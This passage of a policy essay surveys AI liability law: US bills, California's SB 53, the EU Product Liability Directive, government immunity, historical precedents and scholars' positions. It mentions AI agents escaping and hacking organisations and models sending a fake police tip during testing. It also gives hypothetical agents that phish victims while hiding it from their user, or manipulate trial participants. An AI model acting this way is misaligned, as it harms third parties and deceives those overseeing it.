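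The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, would go further on catastrophes. It would free the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also meet the publication condition by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A company that met the condition would owe victims nothing for harm caused by mere carelessness, whereas under the Future of Life Institute's bill even a careful company would pay.

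Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could also affect liability, because the law of negligence and product liability is mostly state law. The effect would depend on the federal law's wording. In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, drafted a bill that provided for a three-year national "learning period" without a patchwork of state AI regulations. Its stated aims also included to "clarify and reinforce the common law" (Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). Under that approach states would hold back from new AI rules, but an injured person could still sue. If a federal law had no such clause, developers could argue that it had displaced the claim.

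According to a March analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a Senate draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. It would override some state AI regulations, but it would let states give people greater protection and might leave general consumer law largely intact. In September other Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care together with a clause to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

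The House has moved away from pre-empting state AI laws. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trahan's later FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

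### California's choice of transparency

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's Attorney General could have sued a company whose violation led to harm, and the bill would have voided contracts that shifted this liability to customers. It would not have given victims a new right to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

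A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which dropped the duty of care. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents to the state. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices in applying its law to influence policy across the United States and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

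Transparency laws may still help people who sue. If a company publishes its precautions and then ignores them, the claimant has a standard to hold it to, which Walters lacked. But the incident reports go to the state, and SB 53 exempts them from public records law, so a victim may never see the most useful document. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, but these are not yet law.

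### Europe's two directives

In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two laws on compensation, one of which, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

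The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly includes software and AI systems, so European courts will not have to decide whether these are products. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, courts can presume the defect or the link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

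The directive helps with most of the obstacles American families face, but it would do little for organisations whose systems were entered by escaped agents. Only individuals can claim compensation, and damage to data used for professional purposes does not count. A company is also not liable for a product it has not placed on the market or put into service, so it would probably not be liable for a model still in testing.

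Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, have pointed to this kind of gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes their calls to protect people and businesses from companies' experiments. Benifei wants a new law on AI liability. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already covers the risks from autonomous agents. The Commission has used the Act to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about their safety practices, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could lead to fines, but not to payments to the organisations that the agents hacked.

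### When the government uses AI

Sovereign immunity still matters when a government uses an AI system. Suppose a doctor at an American veterans' hospital relies on a model that misses a tumour. The patient could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act if the doctor was careless in trusting the model. If every employee took reasonable care and the model was wrong, the government would owe nothing, because the Act does not allow strict liability and neither software nor an outside contractor counts as an employee.

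The patient might argue that the hospital should never have bought the model, but the government would reply that the discretionary function exception protects the purchase as a policy choice. The bars on claims by soldiers, claims arising abroad and claims over combat would block most lawsuits over military AI.

The patient could still sue the developer, unless the developer could use the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court created this defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia, and the co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father blamed the manufacturer for an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Court held that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

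1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that contractors who had to pay for a design the government had chosen would raise their prices, so the government would end up paying for a decision that the discretionary function exception protects. The defence looks weak for an AI developer that sells an agency the same chatbot it sells everybody else, because the agency has probably not approved precise specifications for it. The defence would fit a model built to detailed military requirements much better.

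*Boyle* concerned military equipment, and courts disagree about whether the defence covers civilian purchases, so the developer of the hospital's model might not be able to use it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for the United States, warns that protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies even from liability for risks they should have anticipated. This can happen because the third condition in *Boyle* requires a manufacturer to warn only of dangers it actually knows about, so one that carelessly failed to discover a fault can still use the defence.

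## What the history suggests about when AI liability rules will come

In the ten historical cases, judges' rulings and narrow rules about an easily defined harm tended to come before a general statute, or instead of one. AI liability rules may follow the same pattern, but this is an inference from a small sample, and the cases don't show when those rules will come. Scholars of AI liability mostly argue from tort theory rather than from history, and some of their arguments imply that nobody should wait for harm before making rules.

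### Which substitute remedies might fail

Legislatures gave up the government's immunity when the substitutes for a lawsuit caused trouble for people who could change the law. AI developers have no immunity, but settlements, voluntary payments and insurance can also compensate an injured person without a court deciding who is liable.

Settlements are the least likely of these to make legislators act. Before 1946, the Crown paid people who had good cases, which let ministers leave the law unchanged. Character Technologies and Google similarly settled with several families before a higher court could rule. If developers began to offer less, the families would bear the loss, as injured American soldiers do.

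Voluntary payment depends on the developer's goodwill and on official pressure. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The White House task force's warning weeks later did not name a tribunal to decide what developers owed. Official assurances can take the place of a law for a while, as Somervell's did in 1942. If this arrangement fails, legislators may notice, because OpenAI's agents targeted organisations including federal agencies. South Australia gave up its immunity after unpaid creditors became members of its legislature.

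A gap in insurance is the strongest candidate for what will bring about AI liability rules. If insurers exclude AI from ordinary business policies, a hospital or an airline will want the developer to cover its losses. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that nobody can deploy these systems today unless some human indemnifies them, meaning agrees to cover the losses. In the 1950s a similar gap led reactor makers to ask Congress for a law, and Congress passed one that capped their liability. AI developers might also ask for a law. But General Electric threatened to stop work without one, whereas AI developers have kept building, so a gap in insurance would probably hurt their customers first.

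### Drafts, exemptions and judges

Congress could add a tort bill to a larger law in 1946 because both houses already knew the bill. Legislators who want an AI liability law have several competing drafts. The AI LEAD Act would treat models as products, the Future of Life Institute's bill covers only catastrophes, and the SAFE AI Act protects third parties. Companies also write drafts, and in October 2026 Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The historical cases suggest that whichever draft is available when legislators get an opportunity to act will shape the law, so companies have good reason to prepare one.

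A draft law also has to remain available until there is an occasion to pass it. Britain's 1927 bill had no effect for twenty years, but ministers could still return to the committee's work in 1945. But the European Commission had already abandoned its AI Liability Directive when, as Jahangir reports, incidents involving AI agents revived the debate over who is responsible for harm, including harm during testing.

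The exemptions in these drafts deserve at least as much attention as when one might pass. Britain's exemption for ordinary post lasted 22 years and section 10 lasted 40, while the American discretionary function exception is still in force after 80. If AI laws follow the same course, people who fall outside the first one may wait decades for a second. That might include the families of chatbot users under the SAFE AI Act, and it would include anyone hurt in an incident just below the Future of Life Institute's threshold of 100 deaths. Such thresholds are partly arbitrary. The Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, set its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or injured, Roll Call reported. Unlike most of the old reforms, the AI LEAD Act would cover injuries that happened before it passed.

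The lesson about courts applies most directly to AI. Hyperdimensional points out that judges, juries and legal scholars built most of American strict liability without a vote in any legislature. Indian judges did something similar when they created constitutional compensation. An American judge would find it easier to develop liability rules for AI, because AI developers have no immunity and general negligence law already covers them. Judge Conway needed no new statute to rule that a chatbot app was a product for some of Megan Garcia's claims. But courts can also limit liability, as they did in *Feres* and the Indian gold case, and every settlement removes a case that might have clarified the law.

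### Counting from a start date

To apply the historical lags to AI, we need a date to count from. One candidate is September 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published a framework for an AI law by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley. It proposed making AI companies liable through a regulator and lawsuits by victims. A later candidate is 30 September 2025, when Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act, a complete bill. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by Hawley's office, Hawley compares AI to a toy car, whose manufacturer can be sued by parents if a defect injures their child.

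| Historical lag | Counted from September 2023 | Counted from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Police raids, US: 11 months | 2024 | 2026 |
| Indian chemical industry: 2 years | 2025 | 2027 |
| American nuclear power and Indian constitutional compensation: 3 years | 2026 | 2028 |
| Britain: 26 years | 2049 | 2051 |
| Median of all ten cases: 33 years | 2056 | 2058 |
| British soldiers: 40 years | 2063 | 2065 |
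| United States: 59 years | 2082 | 2084 |
| Three cases with no general change: 70 years or more | 2093 or later | 2095 or later |

Counting from 2023, the three earliest dates have passed without a federal liability law. None of the ten cases took between three and 26 years, so on this count the next date is 2049. That gap is an accident of which cases are in the table. The quick cases also began with an event or a warning rather than a proposal. If we count instead from July 2026, when Congress began to respond to OpenAI's escaped agents, the four shortest lags end between June 2027 and July 2029. The method can give 2027 or 2082, depending on the starting date and the precedent, so it can't be used as a forecast.

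Recent events in Congress seem to point to a much faster pace. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The step from draft to bill took seven weeks, while in India the step from the Law Commission's report to a bill in Parliament took nine years.

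The seven weeks are no better as a forecast. The FRONTIER Act covers audits, transparency and incident reports, not compensation, so its speed is little guide to when a liability law will come. Introducing a bill also means less in Congress than in Britain. The successor to Britain's 1927 draft took twenty years to be introduced, but then passed in less than six months because the government wanted it. In Congress, any member can introduce a bill, and most bills go no further.

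Events since then support this caution. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images published without consent. In mid-September, three years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

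### Objections to the comparison

The most basic objection to this comparison is that injured people can already sue AI developers, so there is no immunity to waive. A waiver takes effect on a particular date, but courts can work out AI liability rules one case at a time, so there may never be a single date when the law changes. The objection is right about most AI injuries, and for those the history of the chemical industry is a better guide than the history of Crown immunity.

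One gap in the law does look like immunity, however. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and hides this from the user. If the user and the developer both took reasonable care, the victims may have nobody to sue successfully. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would have been a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. Britain did much the same for the Army lorries in 1947, when it made the Crown liable for its employees' wrongs even if the Crown itself had not been careless.

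Another objection is that AI changes faster than legislatures or courts can act. Developers release new models several times a year, while the quickest reform in the table took eleven months, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. This is a strong argument against laws that prescribe particular safety techniques, but a weaker one against making developers pay for harm, because that rule does not depend on how the models work. Weil argues that liability adjusts by itself as lawsuits reveal the risks. But lawsuits are also slow. Rajasthan's jeep case took ten years, and the first Camp Lejeune trial began more than four years after Congress allowed the claims. Liability would therefore have to influence developers mainly through the fear of future judgments.

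The hardest objection is that the threat of lawsuits cannot fully deter catastrophes. Nobody could sue over human extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt any company responsible, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. Of the ten historical cases, only the American nuclear law dealt with a danger before it had hurt the people the law would protect. In the other nine, people had already been injured, and survivors or relatives were left to press their claims. Legislatures may well wait for harm again, but that would be a bad plan if the first serious AI disaster were too large for anyone to press claims afterwards.

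Tran (2026) adds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that some AI disasters could cross borders and overwhelm any single country's ability to compensate victims. Tran considers international versions of strict liability and pooled funds but doubts that rival governments would agree to them.

### Four positions on AI liability

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite and impose strict liability. He thinks the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. If someone hits a pedestrian with a large SUV, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the journey needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had done the standard safety tests, not whether it should have released the model at all.

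Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to deal with catastrophes that no company could pay for. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk of a much larger disaster that the deception revealed. This works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm worth H, a company can pay at most M per incident, and N near misses happen for every catastrophe. Expected damages can match expected harm only if N × M is at least H. A million deaths valued at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, so if a company could pay $10 billion per incident, there would have to be 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe. With only ten, the damages would cover 1 percent of the harm. Weil accepts this limit and says governments may need to approve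 models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, prefers negligence to strict liability. One reason he gives in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* is that strict liability takes less account of the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. A company that must pay for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back useful work. Ramakrishnan would have courts strengthen negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty of care for financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. When a model does something close to a crime, the victim's case could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

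Weil's SUV argument is an objection to ordinary negligence law, but Ramakrishnan's second change would address much of it, because the case of the phishing agent's victim would reach a jury. The British Act of 1947 is a partial precedent, since it presumed that the Post Office was at fault for a lost registered packet unless the Crown showed otherwise.

The deeper disagreement is about information. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, and calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Weil's punitive damages are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on near misses coming to light, and a company that expects to pay for a near miss has a reason to hide it. A duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them, would help both proposals. Ramakrishnan goes further and wants regulators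 or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early to rely on liability. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that nobody yet agrees on what careful AI development looks like, that judges and state officials lack technical expertise, and that fifty sets of state rules would burden small companies most. He wants Congress to set clear national rules. Indian history supports part of his argument, because Peacock's remark about sovereign powers in 1861 confused Indian courts for more than a century.

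Weil replies that disagreement about the risks is a reason to use liability, because a regulator, unlike a court, has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is. He adds that strict liability leaves no compliance rules to vary between states. The Indian example also counts against Frazier's argument, because the government there preferred to leave the law unwritten and people with ordinary claims are still waiting. Postponing liability until Congress acts could leave Americans in the same position.

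Ball would rely mainly on contracts. In his proposal, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate who pays for what, with more generous terms for a florist than for a hospital. Participating developers would get protection from tort claims. He says this would not suit catastrophes, for which he suggests a pooled insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

A reader of Ball's essay replied that bystanders have no contract with the developer. Leaving bystanders to bear the loss is a policy choice, and the developer can do far more than they can to prevent the harm. Ball allows for contracts that include payments to third parties, but those third parties would have no say in the terms. When governments gave up immunity, contract claims reached the courts decades before tort claims, and a system built on contracts would again put contract claims first.

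### Could smaller incidents act as triggers?

A small incident can change the law. The Collinsville raids did so within a year, probably because compensating the harm would cost little and few politicians would defend the raids.

The agent incidents of 2026 share those features and have already led to bills. Stanciuc reports that the bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The White House task force issued its warning after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Small incidents can lead to proposals and warnings, but by early December 2026 these incidents had not led to a law.

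If Congress does pass a liability law, the 1974 amendment suggests it will be narrow. It would probably let organisations sue when AI agents hack them, and leave the chatbot cases and the general standard of care to the courts. A narrow law could reduce the pressure for a wider one, since legislators could say they had dealt with the problem.

Weil's punitive damages need hundreds of near misses for each catastrophe to deter developers, whereas Congress may need only one embarrassing near miss to act. Neither punitive damages nor political pressure can work this way if the first serious incident is also the worst.

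### Would an early cap suit AI?

The Price-Anderson Act is the closest precedent for setting liability rules before a disaster. Its supporters can argue that a required pool of money would help compensate victims if the developer went bankrupt. Frontier developers seem able to afford one. If five of them had to match the nuclear industry's pool of about $15 billion, each would owe up to $3 billion after an accident, while the leading developers and their cloud partners are spending hundreds of billions on AI. With so few members, each would also have a large stake in its competitors' safety.

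The cap is harder to defend. Weil argues that it makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to make companies more careful. He adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody has a reliable method for aligning very powerful AI systems with human intentions. The damage from the worst possible nuclear accident can be roughly calculated from the contents of the core and the distance to the nearest city. No comparable calculation exists for AI, so any cap would be even more of a guess than Anderson's $500 million.

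Tran also questions the use of public money, which paid for most of the original nuclear scheme. Governments can justify sharing the risks of vaccines or energy because the public clearly benefits, but the case for underwriting private AI companies is weaker.

Legislators could require the pool without the cap, but developers would presumably resist, and legislators may have to accept a cap to win their support. If so, the nuclear history suggests they could ask for public safety reports, hearings and an expiry date in return. Anderson got the reports and hearings from an industry that needed his bill, and the Act's expiry date made Congress review the arrangement. Even so, the $560 million limit did not change for 25 years.
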